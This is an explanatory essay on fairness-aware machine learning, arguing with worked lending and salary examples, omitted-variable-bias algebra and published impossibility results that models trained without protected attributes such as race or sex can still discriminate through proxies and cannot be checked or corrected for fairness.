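# Why fairness-aware learning needs protected attributes in the training data

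## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Fairness-aware learning, called discrimination-aware learning in older papers, is the branch of machine learning that tries to keep automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, from treating some groups unjustly. These groups are defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or religion on which the law forbids discrimination. In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, the computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė (2015) argued that the obvious precaution of deleting the protected attribute from the data before training defeats its own purpose. Without that information during training, a learning algorithm "cannot actively control non-discrimination", so the resulting model discriminates or doesn't "by chance".

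Suppose a bank has records of past loans, with one row per borrower. Income, years in the current job and postcode are features, which are facts the bank will also have about the next applicant. Whether the borrower repaid is the label, which is what the bank wants to predict. A learning algorithm uses these rows to find a rule that predicts the label from the features. This rule is called the model, and the bank applies it to new applicants.

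Reading the claim correctly requires distinguishing an algorithm from the model it produces. Žliobaitė points out that only models can discriminate, because algorithms don't make decisions about people. An algorithm is discrimination-aware if it includes steps that push the model towards a non-discrimination constraint. A model trained without a race column might well not discriminate, but her point is that nothing in the training would have caused this.

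### What counts as discrimination

Write A for the protected attribute (0 or 1 for two groups), X for the features, Y for the label (1 if the person repays), Ŷ for the decision (1 if the bank lends) and R for a risk score. Direct discrimination, close to the US term disparate treatment, means treating two people differently because of the protected attribute. It is absent when

E(Ŷ | X, A) = E(Ŷ | X),

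that is, when the expected decision for a person with given features does not change with the group. Žliobaitė illustrates this with a "twin test": twins who share every characteristic except gender should receive identical predictions.

Indirect discrimination, close to disparate impact in US law, is an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. A club that accepts only a driving licence as identification shuts out visually impaired people. The standard case in lending is redlining, in which banks refused loans to residents of selected neighbourhoods where far more of the population than average was non-white. Neighbours of different races got the same refusal, so redlining passes the twin test. Žliobaitė therefore adds a condition for features that are related to the protected attribute:

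E(Ŷ | X) = e*(Ŷ | X),

where e* is a constraint that limits how far decisions may vary with those features to what is justified. She admits that finding and defending e* is very hard. The formula really just marks the place where somebody has to make a judgement.

A blind model is trained without the protected attribute and is not given it when deciding, so it passes the twin test automatically. Redlining can still occur because the data still includes postcode, which is a proxy, meaning a permitted variable that carries information about the protected attribute.

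Since e* is so hard to write down, much of the field works with simpler statistics about groups. Demographic parity requires each group to receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay (the true positive rate) and also among people who would default (the false positive rate):

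P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Calibration by group requires that, among people with the same risk score, the outcome occurs equally often in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1), for every score r.

These come apart quickly. Take an invented bank with 100 applicants in each group.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
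| Would repay, and approved | 72 | 45 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Would default, but approved | 4 | 10 |
| Approved in total | 76 | 55 |

Equalized odds holds exactly, since the bank approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Demographic parity fails, since the bank approves 76% of applicants in group 0 and 55% in group 1. Calibration also fails if we treat the decision as a crude two-valued score, because 95% of approved applicants in group 0 repay, compared with 82% in group 1. Calibration and equalized odds also conflict beyond this example. Hardt and colleagues cite a result by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not in general satisfy a criterion equivalent to equalized odds.

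Hardt and colleagues also have two objections to demographic parity. A bank can satisfy it by lending to qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, which can easily happen when the bank has little training data on the second group. And where repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. So a developer who has the protected attribute still has to decide how to use it.

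### Three places where the attribute may be present

The protected attribute can be available during training, when the model makes a decision about a new person, and when somebody tests the decisions. Arguments about "using race" often don't distinguish between these stages. Models fall into three kinds, depending on whether the attribute is available at each of the first two stages.

| | Attribute present in training | Attribute present at decision |
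|---|---|---|
| Blind | no | no |
| Training-only | yes | no |
| Group-aware | yes | yes |

In every row, whether to use the attribute for testing is a separate choice. A lender with a blind model may keep a race column in a locked file for audits, or a regulator may hold one. The missing fourth combination, with the attribute absent from training but present at decision, has little practical use because a model has not learned how to respond to an input that was not in its training data.

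Žliobaitė wants the protected attribute to be available during training but not required by the finished model. She grants that giving a model the attribute as an input may help prevent indirect discrimination, but she rules this out because such a model can treat the twins differently, which is direct discrimination by her definition. In *Algorithms can be biased if trained on biased data*, a University of Helsinki interview for general readers, she explains that developers can explicitly remove the part of the signal that society considers discriminatory only if the algorithm has access to it during training.

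The group-aware method of Hardt and colleagues also uses protected attributes after training. It leaves the existing training process alone and sets a different approval threshold on the resulting score for each group so that the error rates match. Fitting the thresholds takes data that link score, group and outcome. Afterwards the bank needs the score and group of every applicant, which is much more than Žliobaitė requires. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) notes that when protected characteristics are used only in training, developers need them for people in the training and test data, perhaps only for some of those people, and not for the real users who come later.

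"Unawareness" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Hardt and colleagues use "fairness through unawareness" to mean ignoring the protected attribute entirely. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) uses "unawareness" for any setting in which the model may not take the attribute as a direct input, which includes models that use the attribute only during training as well as models that never use it.

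### How the idea developed

The observation behind the claim predates it by several years. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied classification rules of the kind a bank might extract from its credit records. They showed that removing the discriminatory attributes does not guarantee non-discrimination when other background knowledge is available.

*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a longer version of that work by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, gives an example set in New York. A dataset with no race column yields the rule that 95% of residents of postcode 10451 get the bad credit class, against 25% for the whole city. On its own, the rule could be redlining or innocent. The example then adds census data in which 80% of the area's residents are black. Only 5 of every 100 residents avoid the bad rating, so at least 75 of the 80 black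 residents must have it, which is about 94%, or about 3.7 times the city rate.

The auditor in this example never learns any applicant's race, but the census did record race, and the rule caught 95% of the residents. If it had caught only half, the same arithmetic would allow any figure from 38% to 63% for the black residents, and the auditor could not tell whether they fared better or worse than their neighbours.

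Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, list "fairness through blindness" among the defences that fail. They attribute the failure to redundant encoding, in which other data are in practice equivalent to the deleted attribute. They argue that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide a man's homosexuality, and cite an informal study that predicted it from his male friends' stated preferences. Redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even when nobody knows it exists.

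The "awareness" in their title is something else, though. It refers to a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the task at hand, and fairness then requires

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where M(x) is the distribution of outcomes for person x and D is the distance between two such distributions. Similar people get similar chances. Knowing anyone's race is no part of this definition, although Dwork and colleagues expect that comparing people across groups may take human insight and knowledge of the domain. Their paper is good support for the view that blindness fails. It is weaker support for Žliobaitė's remedy.

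*Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) summarises a 2016 study of linear regression by Žliobaitė and the legal scholar Bart Custers, in which a model fitted without ethnicity still carries the ethnic pay gap through its other coefficients. Žliobaitė and Custers therefore concluded that developers need to collect sensitive personal data to guarantee fairness. This puts non-discrimination in conflict with data minimisation, the data protection principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. Žliobaitė reports from personal communication that lawyers favour removing the attribute anyway. She thinks it has to stay in training so that the developer can separate the justifiable part of an observed inequality from the part to eliminate.

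### Verifying and enforcing

Žliobaitė argues that the algorithm must have access to the protected attribute, both to verify how far a model obeys the constraints and to enforce a fair allocation of predictions across groups. These two reasons deserve separate treatment because the case for verifying is much stronger.

Verifying a group criterion requires the protected attribute almost by definition, because A appears in every group formula above. Hardt and colleagues note that everything required to check equalized odds lies in the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome. With two values for each, that distribution has eight numbers, all of which are in the invented bank's table. Without the group column, only four remain: 117 repayers approved and 13 refused, 14 defaulters approved and 56 refused. A different model that approved all 80 repayers in group 0 and only 37 of the 50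 in group 1 would leave the same four numbers. The first model meets equalized odds and the second approves repayers at rates of 100% and 74%, but the remaining data can't distinguish them.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept the claim for group measures in general. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of methods for incomplete data, they say that applying these measures directly requires complete demographic information in both training and evaluation. Indirect methods may need less. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes a way to combine separate, incomplete datasets and obtain every joint distribution consistent with them, which can give useful estimates of fairness. As in the New York example, the protected attribute missing from the lender's file comes from someone else's data.

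The need to verify fairness explains why the attribute must be in the test data, but not why it must be in the training data. Dwork and colleagues remark that their framework can certify a classifier even when fairness depends on data the classification algorithm never had. Similarly, a lender could train a model without race data and pass its decisions to an auditor who has the race column. But the lender could not act on a bad result during training, so to show that the training data need the attribute, Žliobaitė also needs her claim about enforcement.

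The mechanical case for enforcement is simple enough. One common kind of fairness-aware algorithm adds a penalty to the usual training objective, so that it minimises something like

error + λ × | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) |,

where λ sets how much the developer cares about the gap relative to accuracy. Without A, the algorithm cannot compute the second term, and what remains is ordinary training. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, observed the same collapse in two other methods, using US census survey data and four prediction tasks. One method reweights training examples by group and label, and the other blends examples using the group labels. With every protected label hidden from training, both reproduced the results of ordinary training exactly, in all 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed.

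Hiding only some of the labels had a much smaller effect. Tomar ran a simulated audit that recommends one method from a set of candidates. In every setting that kept some labels, even as few as 10%, the recommendation changed less often than when Tomar reran the audit with full labels and a new random seed. The rerun also drew different rows of data, which makes the effect of missing labels look smaller by comparison. The comparison also measures only which method the audit picks, not how fair the resulting model is. Still, it suggests that a developer may not need the attribute for everyone.

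Methods that do without the attribute altogether challenge the claim more strongly. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents an algorithm that divides people into groups without demographic data and trains a separate classifier for each group. In its experiments, the algorithm was fairer and more accurate than baselines that had access to sensitive attributes. That result contradicts Žliobaitė's position if the position is meant to cover every kind of fairness. But the paper uses a preference-based definition of fairness, under which each group should prefer its own classifier to the alternatives, judged by accuracy. A bank could meet that standard and still approve 100% of repayers in one group and 74% in the other. A developer who wants to address a particular gap between particular legally protected groups still needs some way to find out how large it is.

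## How can a model depend on an attribute it never saw?

Postcode is a proxy familiar from redlining, but many other facts correlate with race or sex. Fagan (2025) describes a lending algorithm that does not use race but turns down people who attended a particular high school, and a promotion algorithm that does not use sex but penalises employees who take more paternity leave.

A proxy can also be a combination of features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example. It also mentions the name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself. Combinations are harder to spot because each part may look harmless. Suppose ten features are uncorrelated with one another and each has a correlation of 0.3 with race. Each accounts for only 9% of the variation in race, but together they account for 90%.

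Proxies can cause discrimination without anyone intending it, though Fagan worries about people who use them deliberately to hide it. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) cites Amazon's free same-day delivery as a prominent case where leaving out sensitive attributes did not work. The service excluded mainly Black neighbourhoods, and the paper suggests zip code as a possible proxy.

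If a feature differs between groups, any model that uses it will give those groups different average predictions. Leaving the protected attribute out of training also changes how much weight the model puts on the remaining features. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, and for linear regression a few lines of algebra give its exact size.

### Omitted variable bias

Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, adapt the textbook derivation to salaries. Write y for salary, x for a legitimate feature such as years of education, and s for the protected attribute, coded 0 or 1. They assume that real salaries follow

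y = b0 + b1·x + β·s + e,

where b1 is what a year of education is worth, β is what membership of group 1 adds or takes away, and e is random noise with mean zero. If employers are prejudiced against group 1, β is negative.

A data scientist who wants to be fair drops s and fits a straight line to x and y by ordinary least squares, the standard method, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error. The slope of that line is

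Cov(x, y) / Var(x),

where Var(x) measures how much education varies and Cov(x, y) measures how far education and salary vary together. Substituting the true equation for y gives

Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, b0) + b1·Cov(x, x) + β·Cov(x, s) + Cov(x, e).

Cov(x, b0) is zero because b0 is a constant, Cov(x, x) is just Var(x), and Cov(x, e) shrinks towards zero as the data grow because the noise is unrelated to education. Dividing by Var(x) leaves

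fitted slope = b1 + β·Cov(x, s)/Var(x).

The fitted line always passes through the average x and the average y, which determines the intercept:

fitted intercept = b0 + β·mean(s) − β·[Cov(x, s)/Var(x)]·mean(x).

The appendix by Žliobaitė and Custers omits the term β·mean(s), which is correct only if s is centred (recoded so that its mean is zero). With 0/1 coding, the omission shifts every prediction by the same amount. Their argument still holds because it depends on the slope, which this shift does not change.

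The slope is correct only if group membership made no difference to pay (β = 0) or education is unrelated to group (Cov(x, s) = 0). In a blog post, *omitted variable bias* (2015), Žliobaitė points out that the bias remains even with infinitely many observations. Collecting more rows reduces random error, but the new rows don't include s either.

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, stress that the formula is a mechanical relation between a regression with the attribute and one without it. It holds whether or not the equation describes what causes the outcome, so it also applies to a model meant only for prediction.

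### A worked example with salaries

Suppose that salary in thousands is

20 + 2·(years of education) − 5·s,

plus noise. Half the people have s = 1. Mean education is 14 years in group 0 and 12 years in group 1, and the variance within each group is 3. Average salaries are then 48 in group 0 and 39 in group 1, a gap of 9. Education explains 4 of that (two years at 2 each) and the deduction for group membership explains the other 5.

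For the blind model we need the overall variance of x and its covariance with s. The group means lie one year either side of the overall mean of 13, which adds 1 to the within-group variance, so Var(x) = 4. The covariance is the mean of x·s minus the product of the two means, or 6 − 13 × 0.5 = −0.5. The slope is therefore

2 + (−5)(−0.5)/4 = 2.625,

and the intercept is

20 − 2.5 − 0.625 × 13 = 9.375.

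The blind model overvalues each year of education by 0.625. In the training data, people with less education earn less than education alone would explain, because more of them are in the group that employers underpay, and the model attributes this shortfall to education. Its predicted gap between the group averages is therefore 2 × 2.625 = 5.25, although education justifies only 4.

Removing the protected variable reduces the gap in this example from 9 in the data to 5.25 in the blind predictions, which eliminates three quarters of the unjustified 5. The conclusion in Žliobaitė's post that removal is "likely to amplify discrimination" is therefore too strong here. The remaining 1.25 of the unjustified gap is now part of the model's weight on education, where it is much harder to see, and it also disadvantages poorly educated members of group 0.

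In a linear regression, the blind model passes on β multiplied by the share of the variation in s that the remaining features account for. Here education accounts for a quarter of that variation (1 of education's total variance of 4 lies between the groups), so the model passes on 1.25 of the penalty of 5. With the ten weak proxies described earlier, it would pass on 90%, or 4.5. Adding features cannot lower this share, so a blind model with hundreds of them may reproduce nearly the whole penalty.

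A common justification for leaving race out of a model is that including it does not significantly improve accuracy. Yang and Dobbie report that officials in Allegheny County omitted race from a child welfare screening tool partly for this reason. The lack of improvement could mean that race carried no extra information about risk, but it could equally mean that the other inputs already carried most of what race would have added.

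Yang and Dobbie give a similar example with a yes-or-no outcome, whether a defendant fails to appear in court. They invent 50 Black defendants, 80% of whom have a criminal record, and 50 white defendants, 30% of whom do. In a regression that includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to a defendant's predicted risk. When race is left out, a record adds 70.7 points. The regression without race predicts an average risk of 0.67 for Black defendants and 0.32 for white defendants. When Yang and Dobbie remove the proxy effect, the averages become 0.64 and 0.37.

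### Fitting with the attribute, then averaging it out

The remedy follows directly from the derivation. Fit the regression with s included, so that education gets its correct weight of 2. Then, when predicting, give everyone the average value of s, which is 0.5:

20 + 2x − 5 × 0.5 = 17.5 + 2x.

With this training-only model, the gap between the group averages is now 4, and people with the same education get the same prediction whatever their group. The prediction for someone with 10 years of education rises from 35.6 under the blind model to 37.5, and the prediction for someone with 16 years falls from 51.4 to 49.5.

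Another option in Žliobaitė's post is to drop the race term, which treats everyone as a member of group 0. The resulting formula, 20 + 2x, leaves the same gap of 4 but raises the average prediction to 46, above the actual average of 43.5. Using the average value of s for everyone keeps the total unchanged, which matters to an employer with a fixed wage bill.

The economists Pope and Sydnor had published this remedy several years earlier, in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). They asked how to treat variables such as postcodes and credit scores when the law already prohibits using race, gender and age. They tested their method on data from the US Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which dates from 1993. The system predicts how long people claiming unemployment insurance will stay out of work, or how likely they are to use up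 their benefits. Claimants with high predictions must accept employment and training services early on to keep receiving payments. Pope and Sydnor found that their method can eliminate proxy effects while keeping predictive accuracy that excluding the contentious variables outright would lose.

Žliobaitė and Custers used a much smaller dataset for their empirical demonstration. This public teaching dataset, hosted by Princeton University, records the salary, sex, rank, degree and years of service of 52 professors at a small college. A dataset this small can illustrate the mechanism, but it cannot show how large the bias typically is in the systems lenders and employers use.

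Most automated decisions are not straight-line predictions of a salary. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, extend the idea to classifiers, which sort people into two classes such as "invite" and "reject". Their procedure, "train then mask", has three steps:

1. Train the most accurate classifier possible with the protected attribute included.
2. Set the attribute to the same value for everyone.
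3. Choose the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data.

They judge a model by whether it ranks people within a group in the same order as the most accurate model that uses everything. With education as the only feature, the blind salary model passes, because a steeper line doesn't change the ranking. Now suppose that each year of experience also adds 1 to salary, and that experience is unrelated to group or education. Of two candidates in the same group, one has two more years of education and the other has five more years of experience. With the correct weights, the more experienced candidate leads by 5 to 4. The blind model puts the more educated candidate ahead by 5.25 to 5, so if there is only one interview slot, the wrong person gets it.

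Ghili and colleagues also consider what they call double discrimination, where a minority group outperforms everyone else despite being discriminated against. If the two groups' education in the salary example is swapped, so that group 1 averages 14 years and group 0 averages 12, the blind slope drops to 1.375 and group 1's predicted lead is 2.75, although its education justifies 4. Averaging out s restores the lead to 4. Demographic parity would make this worse by removing the lead altogether.

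The proofs by Ghili and colleagues require a "separable" model, in which the other features combine into a single score that does not depend on the protected attribute. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, has this form. A model is not separable if education counts for more than experience in one group and for less in the other.

In *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023) propose a similar step for models with curved effects. Their model of pregnancy complications adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a developer can train it with race and then set the race curve to zero before use.

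### What the remedy leaves in place

Averaging out s corrects the weight on education but doesn't change the difference in education between the groups, so the predicted gap of 4 remains. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on why group 1 has two years less schooling, which the regression doesn't show. A developer who wants a smaller gap has to impose a fairness constraint or use separate thresholds for each group.

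A recent method shows how much depends on this. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, take a finished classifier f(x, a) that uses the protected attribute a as an input, run it once with each value of a, and average the results:

½·[f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)].

In the salary example this gives 17.5 + 2x again, because the groups are the same size. Arévalo and Oliva prove that the averaged prediction is statistically independent of the protected attribute, but they assume that the features are already independent of it. Under that assumption, any model that uses only the features, including a blind one, is independent of the attribute, so the theorem doesn't show an advantage over deleting the column. They acknowledge that without this assumption the features may still act as proxies.

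The experiments cover three standard datasets and three types of classifier. Averaging cut the difference in favourable decision rates by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point. Those reductions are relative to models that used the protected attribute directly, which are easier to improve on than a blind model. CAFP doesn't require a new applicant's group as input, but it only works on a model trained with the attribute.

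The algebra works for any β, but calling β discrimination requires evidence from outside the regression. The averaged model predicts 41.5 on average for group 1, whose members earn 39, and 45.5 for group 0, whose members earn 48. If the deduction of 5 is pure prejudice, the developer wants these errors. But s may also stand in for something legitimate that the dataset lacks, such as experience, and then the model overrates group 1 and underrates group 0 for no good reason. Ghili and colleagues accept that methods for preventing proxying, including theirs, give up calibration. Evidence of discrimination is harder to find for a lender, since no prejudiced manager decides whether a borrower repays.

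The legitimate feature may be biased as well. Yang and Dobbie note that racial bias in policing can inflate the criminal records of Black defendants. As an alternative, they propose fitting the model only on white defendants, whose records may reflect past behaviour more accurately, and then applying it to everyone. In their hypothetical example, this model adds 66.6 points for a criminal record and lowers the average predicted risk for Black defendants to 0.53. The developer still needs data on race to select the training rows.

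Finally, the remedy fails when education is a perfect proxy for group, because the regression can't separate their effects. If every member of group 0 had exactly 14 years of education and every member of group 1 exactly 12, the data would show a pay gap of 9, but there would be no way to divide it between education and group.

### Why not delete the proxies too?

A developer might try to solve the problem of proxies by removing them along with the protected attribute. Yang and Dobbie call this the excluding-inputs algorithm and regard it as the logical end point of the usual legal view. The salary example shows how much less accurate the predictions become. The last column gives the typical (root mean square) error in predicting actual salaries, in thousands, excluding random noise.

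| Model | Prediction | Gap between groups | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses education and s | 20 + 2x − 5s | 9 | 0 |
| Blind | 9.375 + 2.625x | 5.25 | 2.2 |
| Fitted with s, then averaged | 17.5 + 2x | 4 | 2.5 |
| Education deleted as well | 43.5 for everyone | 0 | 5.7 |

Correcting the weight on education reduces accuracy only slightly compared with the blind model. Deleting education more than doubles the error, because it also discards what education indicates about pay within each group. Ordinary training produces the inflated weight because the blind model predicts what people were actually paid slightly better than the averaged model does, and better than any other straight line in x.

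In real data, removing every input that correlates with a protected attribute may leave nothing to use. Yang and Dobbie argue that nearly every input to a criminal justice algorithm correlates with race, and that developers have dealt with this haphazardly. The US Parole Commission removed employment, education and several other factors from its Salient Factor Score, a tool for parole decisions, because they were "heavily correlated with race", but it kept prior convictions. All eight tools in Yang and Dobbie's survey leave out race but use criminal history. Yet in their data on men released before trial in New York City, Black defendants had an average of 2.29 prior misdemeanour convictions, compared with 1.09 for white defendants.

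Deleting proxies can widen disparities when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) models a decision-maker who has biased beliefs about groups and receives a machine prediction. Removing close proxies may widen disparities if it makes the prediction less informative about true differences between the groups, presumably because the decision-maker then relies more on the biased beliefs.

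A developer also needs data on the protected attribute to find the proxies before deleting them. Measuring the correlation between postcode and race, for example, requires data on race. In a more careful test from *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), an auditor trains one model with the protected attribute and one without, then compares how heavily each relies on the suspect feature. If the reliance barely changes, the model is using the feature for some reason other than its correlation with the attribute. In the salary example, the weight on education falls from 2.625 to 2 once s is available, so education was partly standing in for s. A developer who has only education and salaries can compute the 2.625 but not the 2, and so cannot tell that the weight is too high.

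## In what sense is a blind model fair only by chance?

A blind learning algorithm uses only features and labels. If two populations have the same features and labels and differ only in who belongs to which group, the algorithm returns the same rule for both. That rule may treat the groups equally in one population and very unequally in the other. Žliobaitė states, without proof, that a blind model's fairness is a matter of chance. The argument above proves it but isn't hers.

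### Two populations with the same training data

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants, 50 with high credit scores and 50 with low ones. In the bank's records, 80% of high scorers repay and 40% of low scorers do, so it trains a model that approves the high scorers. Suppose we then divide the applicants into two groups of 50 in two different ways, keeping the repayment rates at each score the same in both groups.

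| | Even split, group 0 | Even split, group 1 | Uneven split, group 0 | Uneven split, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers (approved) | 25 | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| Low scorers (refused) | 25 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Repayers approved | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 32 of 36 | 8 of 24 |
| Defaulters approved | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 8 of 14 | 2 of 26 |

The training file contains the same 100 scores and outcomes in both cases. With the even split, the model satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds exactly. With the uneven split, it approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Among applicants who repay, it approves 89% in group 0 and 33% in group 1. Training on a million applicants in the same proportions would not help, because the two files would still be identical.

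### Rules that are fair under every grouping

Choosing the rule more carefully doesn't solve the problem. If a rule approves some applicants and refuses others because of their features, everyone it approves could be in group 0 and everyone it refuses in group 1. The approval rates would then be 100% and 0%. Only rules that ignore the features satisfy demographic parity under every grouping. The bank can approve everyone, refuse everyone, or hold a lottery with equal chances for everyone, which satisfies parity on average.

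The worst case is milder if the group sizes are fixed and the bank approves nearly everyone. With two groups of 50 and 90 approvals, all 10 refusals might fall in one group, giving approval rates of 100% and 80%. For two equal groups, the largest possible gap is twice the approval rate or twice the refusal rate, whichever is smaller.

Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal approval rates among repayers and equal approval rates among defaulters. If a rule approves some repayers and refuses others, the approved repayers could all be in group 0 and the refused ones in group 1, making the true positive rates 100% and 0%. Defaulters could be split the same way. A rule that satisfies equalized odds under every grouping must therefore treat all repayers alike and all defaulters alike. The only such rules are to approve everyone, refuse everyone, approve only the people who will repay,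 or approve only those who will default. Hardt and colleagues point out that the third rule, which makes no errors, always satisfies equalized odds, but the bank in the example can't use it because it can't tell which of its high scorers will default.

Whether a blind model is calibrated across groups also depends on how the groups are drawn. If some people with a given score repay and others default, a grouping could place all the repayers in one group and all the defaulters in the other, so the same score would correspond to a 100% repayment rate in one group and 0% in the other. Only a score that perfectly separates repayers from defaulters is calibrated under every grouping.

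Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove similar results by keeping each person's group fixed and changing who applies. For any non-constant rule, they construct a pool split evenly between two groups, in which the rule approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. Their result for equalized odds has the same exceptions. In practice, they have in mind two jobs that require similar skills but attract different pools of applicants.

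These proofs all apply to any fixed rule, including one learned with a race column, but the column changes the training. When the file records each person's group, the even and uneven splits produce different files, so the algorithm can return a different rule for each. It can then satisfy a criterion in the population that its data describe. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) makes a related point about Lechner and colleagues' result, noting that the lack of a guarantee for all possible tasks doesn't rule out fairness in a specific one.

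But knowing the split doesn't ensure that a good rule exists. If the score is the only feature and the model can't use group membership when deciding, the bank can equalise approval rates in the uneven split only by giving high and low scorers the same chance of approval. Even without the attribute, some weaker guarantees are possible, such as a ceiling on the average error in any sufficiently large group.

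### When a blind rule does satisfy the criteria

The extreme groupings in these proofs are unlikely in practice, and a blind rule can satisfy any of the three criteria in a particular population. The last column gives sufficient, though not always necessary, conditions for this.

| Criterion | Rules that satisfy it under every grouping | What is enough in a particular population |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Those that ignore the features | The features are independent of group |
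| Equalized odds | Those that ignore the features, the error-free rule and its inverse | The features are independent of group among repayers, and also among defaulters |
| Calibration by group | Scores that separate repayers from defaulters perfectly | Group adds nothing to the features as a predictor of repayment, and each score is the true repayment rate for those features |

Demographic parity can also hold when the features differ between groups, as long as the differences cancel out. For example, one group might have higher incomes but shorter credit histories, and end up with the same approval rate as the other. A developer without the protected attribute could not tell that this had happened.

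The calibration condition holds in both versions of the loan example, since 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers repay in every group. The conditions for demographic parity and equalized odds fail in the uneven split. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports that a score can satisfy both criteria only if the groups have equal outcome rates or the score is useless for prediction. In the uneven split, 72% of group 0 and 48% of group 1 repay, so no useful score could satisfy both.

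### What "chance" means

If group membership were random, blind models would rarely produce large gaps. Dividing the 100 applicants at random into two groups of 50 gives a gap in approval rates with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so a gap of 60 points, as in the uneven split, would almost never occur. With 10,000 applicants, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

Real groups differ in income, schooling and neighbourhood for historical reasons, so collecting more data doesn't make the gaps between them disappear. The data and the training method determine a blind model's gap between groups, just as they determine everything else about the model. "By chance" is best read as meaning that the algorithm does not control this gap, because it doesn't measure the gap or adjust anything in response to it.

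Tomar's simulated audit illustrates this lack of control. In 42% of the decisions made with every group label hidden, ordinary training tied for first place with the two fairness methods that had become equivalent to it, and alphabetical order broke the tie.

A developer also can't reliably make a blind model fair by choosing its features. Lechner and colleagues prove that deleting the same feature can widen or narrow the equalized odds gap, depending on which other features the model uses. This can happen even if the deleted feature is uncorrelated with group membership.

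"Chance" is a poor description of calibration, though. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that an accurate model is also roughly calibrated by group, even if the algorithm never had the attribute. They measure the average distance between people's scores and the actual outcome rate among members of their group with the same score. This distance is at most

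4·√((L(f) − L*) / κ),

where L(f) is the model's average loss, L* is the loss of the best possible predictor that uses both features and group, and κ is a constant that equals 1 for squared error.

Under squared error, the excess loss L(f) − L* has three sources: too little training data, too simple a model, and information about the outcome that group membership carries beyond the features. More data and a more flexible model can reduce the first two, but reducing the third in a blind model requires better features. The third source is zero in the loan example, but not in a case like the earlier salary example, where two people with the same education earn different amounts because of their group.

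Liu and colleagues tested this on a standard dataset of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out the group attribute made the scores only slightly less calibrated. More training data improved calibration, but the scores still violated equalized odds.

They also prove a lower limit on that violation, measured as the difference between each group's average score and the average for everyone with the same outcome. For the best predictor, the typical difference is at least C × Q. Q is the average distance between a group's outcome rate and the overall rate, and C is the share of variation in outcomes that the features and group leave unexplained. In the uneven split, Q is 12 percentage points and C is 5/6, so the limit is 10 points, which is exactly the difference in the loan example. Ordinary training therefore pushes a model towards calibration and, where outcome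 rates differ and prediction is imperfect, away from equalized odds.

### Why blind models tend to favour groups with higher averages

Group 1 loses out in the uneven split and also has the lower repayment rate. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a simulated lending exercise based on a US Census survey. A model predicted whether people would report being able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities in 2016, using only their total assets, total debt and monthly income from two years earlier. It had no information on education. About 93% of people who had studied beyond high school met these payments, compared with 89% of everyone else. At every cut-off, the model approved a smaller share of the less educated group than of the more educated group, among both reliable and unreliable payers.

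The cause is uncertainty. When the data say little about an individual, the best prediction stays close to the average for people with similar finances. Those finances differ between groups, so each group's scores bunch around its own average even though the model never sees the group. In Reich's model, a person in group g with true repayment ability a has an expected score of

(1 − γ)·μ + γ·a,

where μ is the average ability in group g and γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. As γ approaches 1, the group average stops mattering.

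Reich illustrates this with average abilities of 0 and −1 and a score that captures half the variation. Someone whose true ability is 1 then has an expected score of 0.5 in the higher group and 0 in the lower group. If the lender approves only scores above 1, the model gives this person a 24% chance of approval in the higher group and an 8% chance in the lower one. The gap is much smaller with a lenient cut-off of −1, where the chances are 98% and 92%.

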